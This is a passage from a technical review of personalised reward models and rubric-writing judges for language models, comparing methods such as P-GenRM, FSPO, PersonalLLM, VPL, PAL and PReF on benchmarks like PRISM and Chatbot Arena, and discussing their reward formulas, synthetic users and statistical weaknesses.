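| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factuality | 20 | 25 |
| Fluency and clarity | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity | 10 | |
| Diversity of ideas | 10 | |
| Philosophical engagement | | 15 |
| Values and tone | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

The rubrics share 75 of their 100 points, so they will probably rank most pairs of answers the same way. The main difference makes sense, since philosophical engagement matters for a question about morality but hardly matters for a playlist.

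The weights don't always follow from the analysis before them. For the moral question, the model generated an analysis stating that this user's own weight for values "jumps to 30" on ethical topics, but then gave values a weight of 5, half their weight for music. The analysis would mislead a developer who read it to find out why an answer won.

The rubric may also justify a choice the model has already made. The model sees both answers before it writes anything, and it is instructed to choose weights that suit the particular comparison. If it favours the longer answer, it can give depth a high weight, and training would reward that rubric whenever the verdict was right.

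### Three stages of training

Zhang and colleagues began training by having OpenAI's o3 write evaluations from users' past choices and stated preferences. They discarded the poor evaluations and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to imitate the rest.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model no longer sees users' statements and has to infer their preferences from a few past choices. It writes several evaluations of each pair, and the training algorithm, GRPO, makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

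R = 0.5 × process + 1.0 × outcome.

The outcome term is 1 if the user's preferred answer gets the higher score and 0 if it doesn't. The process term is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. Chatbot Arena's users didn't state any preferences, so a language model has to guess them from past choices.

With these weights, an evaluation scores at least 1 if its verdict is correct and at most 0.5 if it is wrong, apart from a 0.1 penalty for formatting errors. The process term therefore affects the ranking only among evaluations with the same verdict. An evaluation that covers everything the user cares about but picks the wrong answer scores lower than one that picks the right answer with an irrelevant rubric.

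The final stage gradually raises the share of hard pairs, and it drops the process term so that the model can try a wider range of criteria on them.

The table shows the accuracy of the 8B model on PersonalRewardBench after different amounts of training.

| Training | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain judge) | 56.37% | 52.04% |
| Imitation only | 66.76% | 57.08% |
| Imitation, then process reward only | 69.05% | 60.94% |
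| Imitation, then outcome reward only | 70.22% | 62.70% |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 71.07% | 63.82% |
| All three stages | 72.68% | 65.32% |

Imitation brings the largest gain on Arena (10.4 points), while reinforcement learning brings the largest on PRISM (6.7 points). But the plain judge gets no information about the user, so the gain from imitation includes the effect of adding the user's past choices. Given the same instructions as o3 and the user's information, the untrained 8B model already reaches 62.20% on Arena and 58.33% on PRISM.

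Training on the process reward alone did not reward the model for correct verdicts, but it still raised accuracy over the imitation stage by 2.3 points on Arena and 3.9 on PRISM. The PRISM gain is over three times its standard error. Because PRISM users had stated their preferences, this is good evidence that a rubric closer to what people say they want also predicts their choices better. Adding the process reward to the outcome reward raises accuracy by only about a point, which is within the margin of error.

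*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough to get the weights right. Its model writes a weighted rubric for each emotional-support conversation, without a profile of the user. A rubric can favour the right answer while giving the most weight to something that answer doesn't do, so the training also checks that the largest weight goes to the kind of support the preferred answer uses most.

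### Better than a shared reward model

Unlike SynthesizeMe's judges, P-GenRM beats a shared scalar reward model, both with and without SynthesizeMe's personas.

| Model | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared scalar model | 67.21% | 71.12% | 63.27% | 63.44% |
| Scalar model with SynthesizeMe | 69.78% | 72.05% | 62.84% | 63.74% |
| P-GenRM | 72.68% | 73.42% | 65.32% | 66.21% |

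P-GenRM beats the shared model on Arena by 5.5 points at 8B and 2.3 at 70B, and on PRISM by 2.1 points at 8B and 2.8 at 70B. These leads are 2 to 2.6 times their standard errors, except for the 70B model on Arena, where the lead is smaller than its standard error. The 8B model also beats o3, which wrote the evaluations the 8B model learned from. o3 scores 69.14% on Arena and 63.87% on PRISM when given its full instructions.

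Personalisation may not account for all of this lead. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before scoring and learns through reinforcement learning, while the scalar model does neither. A generative model trained the same way but without user information would show how much these differences matter, though Zhang and colleagues did not include one.

### Sampling rubrics and borrowing them from similar users

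A rubric inferred from three choices is partly guesswork, and the model writes a somewhat different one each time. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by sampling several rubrics for the user and averaging the scores. They also use rubrics from similar users, as a film recommender uses the ratings of people with similar taste.

To find similar users, they turn every persona into a list of numbers with an embedding model and sort the lists into 50 clusters. Personas with similar wording may belong to people who choose differently, so a training step adjusts the centre of each cluster to make it better at predicting choices. It combines the centre with the request and the user's past choices into a vector z, and minimises

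−log σ(z·y⁺ − z·y⁻),

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers. Two penalties keep the centre from moving too far from its cluster or too quickly.

For a new request, P-GenRM finds the nearest cluster and picks the n users most similar to this one. It then scores the same answers n more times, each time with one of those users' past choices and persona in place of the user's own. With m rubrics of the user's own, the final score is

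s = (1/m) × (sum of the m own scores) + (1/n) × (sum of the n borrowed scores).

The table shows the results for the 8B model.

| Own rubrics | Borrowed rubrics | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 72.68% | 65.32% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.61% | 65.79% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.87% | 66.66% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.59% | 67.65% |
| 8 | 4 | 74.30% | 67.54% |
| 8 | 8 | 74.89% | 67.44% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.92% | 68.06% |
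| 16 | 16 | 72.59% | 64.61% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.90% | 57.65% |

The best combination, 16 of the user's own rubrics and eight borrowed ones, scores 3.2 points higher on Arena and 2.7 higher on PRISM than a single rubric. It beats 32 of the user's own rubrics by less than half a point on both datasets, well within the margin of error. Borrowing therefore seems mainly to save computation, since 24 scorings perform about as well as 32.

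The row with none of the user's own rubrics also comes close to the control that SynthesizeMe and PLUS lacked, in which the model judges with somebody else's information. Accuracy is 6.7 points lower on Arena and 8.1 points lower on PRISM than with eight of the user's own rubrics, even though the other people were chosen for their similarity to the user. P-GenRM must therefore be learning something about the individual from three choices. The difference may slightly overstate how much it learns, because a neighbour's persona may have been written for a different request.

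With 16 of the user's own rubrics, increasing the borrowed rubrics from eight to 16 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on Arena and 3.5 on PRISM, leaving it slightly below that of a single rubric. The PRISM drop is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

This loss is surprising given the formula. The borrowed average has the same total weight however many rubrics go into it, so extra neighbours can't outweigh the user's own rubrics, and a larger average should be less noisy. The ninth to sixteenth neighbours are probably less like the user than the first eight. Their rubrics make up half of the borrowed average, and if they often favour the wrong answer, they can cancel out the help from closer neighbours. Arena has only 131 users, so 16 neighbours are about an eighth of them. But the loss was just as large on PRISM, which has 720 users, so a shortage of similar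 people can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the task is highly specific to each user. They don't report a test of 16 borrowed rubrics without the user's own, which would show whether the borrowed average itself gets worse.

The paper also overstates how much the clusters contribute. It compares 72.68% accuracy on Arena with no clusters to 74.30% with 50 clusters, eight own rubrics and four borrowed ones. But the 72.68% comes from a single rubric. Eight own rubrics with none borrowed score 73.61%, so borrowing adds 0.7 points on Arena and, by the same calculation, 1.8 on PRISM. The number of clusters makes little difference, since accuracy varies by less than 1.3 points between 25 clusters and 125.

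Clusters also make it possible to check whether accuracy is lower for small groups of users. When every PRISM cluster counts equally, the 8B P-GenRM scores 65.21%, almost the same as its 65.32% over all pairs. The shared model built on Llama 70B drops from 63.44% to 60.64%, so it does worse in the smaller clusters. P-GenRM's accuracy ranges from 58% to 75% across clusters, but half of the clusters have 105 pairs or fewer, and chance alone would produce about that much variation. Because the clusters group people by persona, not by how often they disagree with the majority, similar accuracy across clusters doesn't show that the model predicts dissenters well.

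The extra rubrics add fairly little computing time. On eight graphics processors, scoring the Arena test set took 14 minutes with one rubric and 23 minutes with 16 of the user's own rubrics and eight borrowed ones. The 8B scalar model with SynthesizeMe took 24 minutes. The model spends much of its time processing the long prompt, which it does only once for all of a user's own rubrics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that outputs a score directly, without writing an evaluation, may be faster.

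### Fixed personas against per-request personas

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a persona for each request is better than a fixed one by comparing their instructions with SynthesizeMe on the same untrained judges.

| Judge | Arena, no user information | Arena, SynthesizeMe | Arena, per request | PRISM, no user information | PRISM, SynthesizeMe | PRISM, per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
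| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.37% | 61.07% | 62.20% | 52.04% | 54.70% | 58.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.02% | 63.14% | 65.55% | 54.02% | 58.19% | 61.61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.82% | 62.57% | 64.22% | 55.01% | 56.33% | 58.01% |
| o3 | 64.47% | 67.73% | 69.14% | 56.34% | 58.49% | 63.87% |

The per-request method wins all eight comparisons. On Arena its lead is only 1.1 to 2.4 points, less than one standard error for every judge. On PRISM the lead is larger, from 1.7 points with Qwen to 5.4 with o3.

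The PRISM comparison isn't quite fair, because P-GenRM's per-request prompt includes the user's stated style requirements and their ratings of qualities such as factuality, and SynthesizeMe uses neither. In Zhang and colleagues' separate test of o3 on part of PRISM, adding this information to an inferred persona raised accuracy by about 2 points. It could therefore account for a good part of P-GenRM's lead, which is small on Arena, where users didn't provide such information.

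The two methods also differ in that the per-request prompt calls for a weighted rubric, while SynthesizeMe supplies a persona and selected demonstrations. A cleaner experiment would give one judge the same information each time and have it write the persona and rubric either once per user or once per request. Without that experiment, the table is better evidence that the combination of persona, rubric and stated preferences works than that a persona should change with the request.

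### Turning raw history into a rubric

Ma and colleagues found on Personalized RewardBench that a user's history can make a reward model less accurate if the model has to interpret it unaided. When they gave ordinary reward models ten past questions retrieved from the user's history along with the current one, the models were less accurate than they had been with no user information.

They then trained a separate language model, which they call a planner, to read the history and the current question and write a rubric. The planner learned from about 24,000 LaMP-QA questions and their rubrics. When reward models received the planner's rubric instead of the history, their accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no user information.

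Ma and colleagues attribute the harm to unfamiliar input, since these reward models were trained only on requests and answers. That can't be the full explanation, because a rubric is also unfamiliar input. But a rubric is shorter and concerns the current question, so the reward model no longer has to infer what a person's old questions imply about the new one.

Some of the planner's success may come from learning what LaMP-QA rubrics usually contain. In the supervisor example, a PhD student asks whether to admit to being bored, so anyone could guess that the rubric includes communication with the supervisor. Without the history, it would be much harder to guess that the rubric also includes a comparison of proposed methodologies. Training another planner without users' histories would help separate the effect of the histories from that of general knowledge about the rubrics, but the experiment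 didn't include this comparison.

Ma and colleagues also trained reward models to use a persona directly. They trained five methods on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a persona, and tested each in three subject areas. The persona raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 with Llama 3.2 3B. The highest score, 71.15% on lifestyle questions, came from a 3B Bradley–Terry model without a persona, and adding one lowered its score to 68.55%. Many of these changes are smaller than the 3-point margin of error. For Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe, the version "without" a persona still received other context about the user, so we can learn little about personalisation itself from the comparison.

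### Checklists written without seeing the answers

In *P-CHECK*, Seo and Lee (2026) also have a model write criteria for each user and request, but they don't give it the answers it will help to judge, so it can't fit the criteria to an answer it already prefers.

Seo and Lee first tested whether judges could recognise the right criteria, using 100 users from PersonalRewardBench. Each judge saw a user's history and request, and chose between a checklist that justified the user's choice and one that justified the opposite choice. Four judges, including GPT-4o, did little better than guessing. Giving the judges the right checklist improved their verdicts a great deal, while giving them a persona based on the user's labelled choices helped only slightly. The checklist came from the user's other choices on the same request, so it was more informative than what a chatbot would have before the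 user had seen any answers. Still, the result suggests that judges find it harder to work out a user's criteria than to apply them.

To train the checklist writer, GPT-4o-mini summarises a user's history and lists criteria that the preferred answer meets and the rejected one doesn't. Seo and Lee then weight the criteria by how well they separate this user's taste from other people's. They find three users with very different preferences and generate an answer for each. Every answer gets a grade from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The weight of a criterion depends on how much closer the other answers come to the preferred one when that criterion is removed:

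weight of k ∝ max(0, ratio without k − ratio with k),

where the ratio is the other answers' average total divided by the preferred answer's total. Suppose the preferred answer earns 9 and 8 on two criteria, and the others average 3 and 7. The ratio is 10/17, or 59%. It rises to 7/8, or 88%, without the first criterion and falls to 3/9, or 33%, without the second. The first criterion gets all the weight.

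A 3B Llama model learns to write such checklists from the summary and the request. On PRISM, its checklists raised an 8B Llama judge's accuracy from 52.80% to 65.11%, almost the same as P-GenRM with a single rubric. Training the model to write a free-form rationale from the same user information gave only 55.47%, so listing separate criteria seems to matter.

It is less clear how personal the checklists are. Five judges scored between 53% and 60% on PRISM without them, and between 63% and 65% with them. The checklist evidently determines most of the verdict, but this may be partly because it describes what PRISM users like in general. Leaving out the answers written for other users lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error, while removing the weighting altogether lowered it by 5.1 points.

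Seo and Lee note that some preferences, such as those about tone or pacing, are hard to state as checklist rules, and that a mistaken criterion distorts the score of every answer. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) extends user-specific criteria to images, where taste may be even harder to put into words.

### One rubric per user

Other researchers have kept the rubric but written it only once per user. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, want criteria that reflect lasting traits and not the demands of one task. Their method, PARL, learns from texts the user has written, and keeps a criterion r only if

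(number of past texts that satisfy r) / (number of past texts) ≥ τ.

With τ at 1.0, a single exception removes a criterion. This excludes features that appear in only one text by chance, but it would also remove a preference for brevity that applies only in the car. The check is also fairly weak because it uses the same texts that suggested the criteria. Some criteria that pass will be true of nearly everybody, so Qiu and colleagues add reinforcement learning that rewards rubrics for scoring the user's real text above imitations by personalised language models. The rubric therefore describes how someone writes, which may differ from what they want to read.

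*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes another fixed rubric, for people who chat with role-playing characters. A language model writes the rubric from a user's past sessions and the user's comments on them, and the judge then scores new sessions without using the history again. This makes scores easier to compare over time, but the rubric can't adapt when the user's taste changes.

User-specific criteria can be worse than general ones when preferences change quickly. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) uses rubrics to govern what an assistant should remember about a user. Adding personal criteria to a universal rubric lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for users who interacted often and had volatile preferences. The paper suggests this happened because their preferences changed before enough reliable evidence had accumulated. The experiment had only 20 personas in four groups, so one or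 two unusual personas could have produced the loss.

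## Training on synthetic users

The persona and rubric writers described so far learned mostly from the choices of real people, who each make only a few. A model that has to adapt to a new user after a handful of choices needs to be trained on thousands of other users, each with enough choices to divide into context pairs and target pairs in many different ways. PRISM has 1,396 participants, and the ten whom *EXACT* (2026) sampled to test another personalisation method had about 20 pairs each. Some researchers therefore create synthetic users, who can make as many choices as computing time allows. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), for example, language models with reader profiles supply the preferences used to train a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations.

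### FSPO: practising on many small tasks

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on synthetic users and tests it on real people. Its method, few-shot preference optimization, treats each user as a small learning task. Each training step draws a user, puts up to eight of that user's choices in the prompt, and has the model predict the user's choice on a different pair of responses. When the same user comes up again, the program draws different choices. The model learns to infer a user's taste from a few examples, so it can adapt to a new user without changing its weights.

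FSPO doesn't need a separate reward model. It fine-tunes a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, and uses the chatbot's own probabilities as scores:

r(x, y | C) = β log [π(y | x, C) / π₀(y | x, C)],

where C stands for the user's context pairs, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. An answer gets a high score if training has made it more likely for this user. Apart from a constant factor, the loss on a target pair is

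(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − ½)².

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens, but the loss used here rises again once the gap exceeds ½, so training does not keep widening the gap. The trained model can score answers or write a personalised answer itself.

In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. During training it writes several descriptions from the same context pairs and learns to prefer those closest in meaning to the user's true description. This is possible only because each synthetic user comes with a true description. In the paper's example, the user is a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who likes spontaneous adventures and dark humour. From her choices, the model described a "thoughtful, empathetic, and nature-loving individual" who values experiences over possessions. Singh and colleagues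 consider this a good match, but the description leaves out the travel and the writing, and much of it would fit many people. When asked about volunteering, the model suggested community gardens and animal shelters.

### How to invent a million choices

The researchers generated 1.378 million examples, including test data, for three tasks. The first is writing reviews that are positive or negative, and short or long. The second is explaining things at a given level of education. The third, Roleplay, covers everyday questions such as what to cook or where to travel, and is the one they tested on people.

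A Roleplay user starts as an age, a gender and a place, which a language model expands into a short description. GPT-4o writes some questions that anybody might ask and others that only people with a certain trait would ask. To get answers that differ in substance, a model first lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. A language model then reads the user's description and picks which of two answers this user would prefer. It judges every pair in both orders, and the researchers drop the pair if its choice changes.

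Short descriptions leave many choices open. If a description doesn't mention diet, the labelling model may choose vegan cake for the user in one pair and a steakhouse in another. To avoid such inconsistencies, the model picks an answer at random when the description doesn't settle a choice, then adds a line to the description that would justify that answer. It then relabels the user's pairs with the fuller description.

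Singh and colleagues say that for the model to work for real people, the data must be diverse, so that the model is trained on many kinds of taste. Each user must also be consistent, because a model can't learn to infer a taste that changes from pair to pair. They measure consistency by the entropy of the preference labels, which is 1 bit if a description leaves a choice at 50:50 and about 0.29 bits at 95:5. Users should also agree with each other to some extent, so that what the model learns from one user helps it with the next. They regenerated data when users disagreed too much.

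The case for diversity comes partly from robotics, where engineers vary a simulator's friction, lighting and other details so that a robot trained in it can cope with the real world. The argument is reasonable, but the human study tested only one version of the data, so it can't show how much either property matters.

### From 87% to 70%

With synthetic users, GPT-4o served as the judge. It read the user's true description and chose between an answer from the method and one from the original Llama model, which had no information about the user. The table gives the results on Roleplay for 1,500 synthetic users who were not in the training data. (One passage in the paper calls them real users by mistake.)

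| Method | Win rate over the original model |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers, with the user's past choices in the prompt | 62.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training, no user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

The 87% in the paper's abstract is an average over the three tasks, and the published figures give that average only if Roleplay is counted as 90.3%. The education task raises the average, with win rates of 97.8% on its easy version and 91.8% on its hard version. This is unsurprising, since answers for a child and for an expert are easy to tell apart.

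The paper's human study had 25 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each participant first chose between two answers to nine questions, then compared FSPO's answers to 11 new questions with those of a baseline. Participants clearly preferred FSPO's answers, which won 71.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same data. The abstract gives the result as 70%. The researchers kept length, formatting and the number of viewpoints similar, so these can't explain the wins. If each win rate comes from 275 choices, its margin of error is about ±5 points, or somewhat wider because each person made 11 of the choices.

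Singh and colleagues list the human results under plain FSPO, so the fairest comparison is between 82.6% with synthetic users and 71.2% with people. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. GPT-4o judged the synthetic tests by the same procedure used to label the training data, which dropped pairs where its verdict depended on the order of the responses. If GPT-4o were consistent on 70 of 100 pairs and FSPO won 58 of those, the win rate would be 83%, but counting the other 30 as coin tosses would lower it to 73%. People had to choose on every pair. They also have tastes that no description covers, and they sometimes choose carelessly.

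It is less clear that people preferred the answers because they were personalised. On Roleplay, a model trained on pooled preferences without any user information won 72.4% of comparisons against the original model, while FSPO won 82.6%. More than two thirds of FSPO's gain over an even split may therefore have little to do with the individual. With four or fewer past choices in the prompt, FSPO did no better than the pooled model (72.1% with four). The human study didn't include the pooled model or show participants answers written for somebody else. A 71% win rate is about what one would expect if FSPO had learned to write answers that most people like.

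Singh and colleagues also trained FSPO on PRISM itself and report a pairwise accuracy of 82.8%, against 61.7% for a pooled model. The 82.8% is hard to reconcile with other results, such as the best P-GenRM score on PRISM, 68.1%. They don't say whether a user's context and target pairs could come from the same message. If they could, the overlap between PRISM's pairs would reveal some of the answers.

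### PersonalLLM: users made by mixing reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, build users without descriptions. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight strong language models answer each one, and scored every answer with ten public reward models. A user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum

R(x, y | user) = w₁RM₁(x, y) + w₂RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀RM₁₀(x, y).

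An example with three reward models shows how two users can disagree about the same two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Reward model 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Reward model 3 | 5 | 5 |
| User with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| User with weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

For the first user, A's score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.2. The second user prefers B because reward model 2 has most of the weight. If all three reward models had preferred A, every possible user would have too, since no weight can be negative. The method can therefore only produce disagreements that already exist among the reward models.

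The researchers draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly it spreads the weight. Their main experiments use α = 0.05, which makes the average sum of the squared weights (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) = 0.7, so a user's largest weight is at least 0.7 on average. Most of the thousands of users are therefore close copies of one of ten reward models. Raising α mixes the models more evenly but makes the users more alike.

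Zollo and colleagues chose this method because users made from persona prompts agree too much. They gave 1,000 personas to a single reward model and used it to pick the best of eight answers for each persona. A majority of personas had the same favourite answer on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half for the weighted users. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on roughly 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with weighted users. The scorer was an ordinary reward model that had not been trained to read personas, so the personas may not have affected its scores. A language model prompted to play each persona might have produced more disagreement.

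The comparison also doesn't show how much real people would disagree about these answers, because the researchers didn't ask any. They did compare their simulated users' answers to the OpinionQA survey questions with those of Americans. The match scored 0.839, where 1 is perfect, which is higher than any language model scored in the original OpinionQA study. But for people earning under $30,000, ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.833, close to the simulated users' 0.838. The measure compares only the overall shares of each answer, so it would not change if the simulated users swapped opinions with one another. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which matches simulated people with their real counterparts in 19 studies, describes such population-level measures as arguably less informative than comparing each pair directly.

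### Which kind of invented user is more useful?

Users with descriptions are better suited to training a model that writes personas, because its output can be checked against a true description. Their weakness is that a language model generates their preferences and may rely on stereotypes of, say, a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst. Singh and colleagues reply that the random choices added to each description allow for combinations of tastes the model would never have produced. These choices make the users more varied but not realistic, because real tastes are correlated and random additions don't reproduce those correlations.

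Synthetic users built by weighting reward models avoid stereotypes about groups and can easily label any number of answers, but their disagreements may not resemble human ones. Developers usually train the reward models on pooled preferences, so two models may differ because of their training data or random errors, not because they represent different kinds of people. Testing on these users also favours methods that represent a user as a weighting of shared reward functions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses such a method and includes PersonalLLM among its tests, where users are weightings by construction. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests a similar method on 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven opposing pairs, though it also tests on PRISM.

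Both kinds of user are more consistent than people, and neither was built to predict what a particular person would choose. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim that their users are faithful to human behaviour. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs where progress on artificial tasks carried over to practical uses. Progress on personalisation with simulated users may carry over too, but VPL's large gain with the simulated users of UF-P-2 disappeared with real people.

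### Simulated and real users in the same experiment

The most direct comparison comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited PRISM's participants back after two years. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, and ranked them. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and self-described values and chatbot preferences.

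In one condition, GPT-4o ranked the chatbots after reading the person's real conversations, and in the other, after holding its own. As a ceiling, the researchers measured how well each person's ranking agreed with that person's own scores. The last column converts the rank correlations they report into the share of chatbot pairs ranked in the same order, with ties counting as half.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Pairs in the same order |
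| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own scores | 68.8% | about 79% |

GPT-4o did better than chance but much worse than the person's own scores. It also strongly favoured whichever chatbot came first in its prompt. After its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people's choices stayed close to 25% for each position. Randomising the order prevents this bias from favouring one chatbot overall, but the bias still adds noise to every simulated choice.

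The simulated users also chose far more similar topics than real people did. They tended to pick general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion or immigration to the UK. Other studies find similar uniformity in choices. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated many personas choosing where to click first on a screen, and found that they picked only 1.16 different places on average. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), detailed personas of real participants led to much the same preferences as personas with no features. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that personas written by language models can also produce errors in aggregate, such as election forecasts far from the real results.

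Better simulators may reduce these problems. *DeepPersona* (2025) generates much richer personas and reports closer agreement with surveys. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes the uniformity to the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and recommends simulating people with models that haven't had it. Kirk and colleagues also note that they tested a simple persona prompt, not the best available simulator. Still, GPT-4o also judged FSPO's synthetic tests, although the people in those tests were invented, so their descriptions were complete by definition.

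Simulation did better at ranking the chatbots overall. Simulated and human results had a correlation of 0.98 or higher, though this is a fairly easy test with only four chatbots. Two of the four had been fine-tuned on PRISM preferences, one on all users' choices pooled and the other with a learned vector for each user. People slightly preferred the personalised one. GPT-4o ranked the two the same way when it held its own conversations, but reversed the order when it read the real conversations. Simulated users can therefore identify a clearly better chatbot, but they are unreliable for the small differences that claims about personalisation often depend on.

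With human participants, the personalised model did only slightly better than the pooled model. When participants picked the best of four opening answers, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original Llama model 22.0%, and a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt 17.7%. After full conversations, they scored the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, but only 1.5 points higher than the pooled model. Most of the improvement over the original therefore came from training on people's preferences in general, and the same could be true of FSPO's improvement.

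## Representing the user by numbers instead of text

The personalised chatbot that PRISM's participants slightly preferred used a user vector, fitted during training to that person's past ratings, instead of a written description. Such a vector can record slight preferences that a written profile would leave out, and nobody has to describe the user's taste in words. But a reward model can learn to ignore the vector.

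### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar and colleagues introduced VPL, which trains an encoder and a reward model together. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. The encoder combines the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in each context pair, and an attention layer merges the user's pairs into a normal distribution over user vectors, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the vector. The reward model draws a vector z from this distribution and computes the score r(x, y, z). The distribution can be wide for a user whose choices are few or inconsistent.

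Training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − β · KL(q(z | context pairs) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first part is the Bradley–Terry objective with the user vector added. The second part penalises the difference between the user's distribution, q, and a standard normal distribution. For each number in the vector, this penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25. It keeps all users' vectors in one region, so that a new user's vector is likely to resemble those the reward model met in training.

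Poddar and colleagues found that differences in the size of users' scores caused problems when they trained policies on these rewards. Choices between two answers do little to determine the size of the scores, so one user's scores may spread far more widely than another's, and a policy shared by all users then learns mostly from those with large scores. The researchers replaced each score with the average probability that the answer would beat other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1. This improved the policies in simulated robot tasks.

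The system can also use the distribution to ask a new user the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In a simulated control task, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### Prototypes and shared rewards

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. They start from the ideal point model, a theory from 1950 in which each person has an ideal in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In the PAL-A version, the score is

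r(x, y | u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖², with a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K,

where f is a learned mapping, a_u is the user's ideal point and p₁ to p_K are prototypes that all users share. (The paper leaves out the minus sign and treats lower scores as better.) The weights w belong to the user. None can be negative, and they add up to 1.

In PAL-B, the ideal can change with the prompt. Each prototype is now a function g_k of the prompt, and the score measures how well the answer lines up with the user's mixture of them:

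r(x, y | u) = f(y) · (w₁g₁(x) + … + w_K g_K(x)) = w₁[f(y) · g₁(x)] + … + w_K[f(y) · g_K(x)].

PAL-B models each user's reward as a weighted average of K shared reward functions. To add a new user, the system fits only that user's K weights.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which summary length decides every preference. Most users prefer the longer summary and the rest prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten choices from each unseen user, the best model scored 91.6% on unseen users, against 92.8% on known ones. An earlier method from Li and colleagues, which also learns numbers for each user, scored 91% on known users but 55% on unseen ones, no better than a model without personalisation. This shows the value of being able to fit new users from little data. However, the task is very easy, because two prototypes leave only one free number per user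 and all ten choices depend on length.

Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF), the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also adds up shared rewards, but its weights can be negative:

r(x, y | u) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_J φ_J(x, y).

Suppose that φ₁ measures detail and φ₂ measures formality. Answer A scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for formality, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.6. For a user with weights of −2 on detail and 1 on formality, A's total is −1.6 and B's is 0, so the model predicts an 83% chance that the user prefers B. The negative weight expresses a dislike of detail. PAL-B would need a separate prototype for people who dislike detail.

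The base rewards φ come from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Training fits weights and base rewards that together reproduce the recorded choices. Many solutions fit equally well, since doubling every base reward and halving every weight changes no prediction. PReF therefore penalises large weights and starts from a standard factorisation of the table, because results varied widely between runs that started from random values. LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, is named after the same idea, since mathematicians call a table "low-rank" if a few shared columns can reproduce it.

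Once the base rewards are fixed, fitting the model to a new user is an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns. On PRISM prompts, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement. PReF selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's answers so far, and 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

The weakness of this approach is that it needs several people to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants each had their own conversations, so the researchers had language models play participants and supply 50 judgements per prompt. Their "PRISM" results therefore describe simulated users. The comparison with VPL and PAL also uses simulated users, each with two traits, such as preferring short answers.

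| Choices from the new user | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
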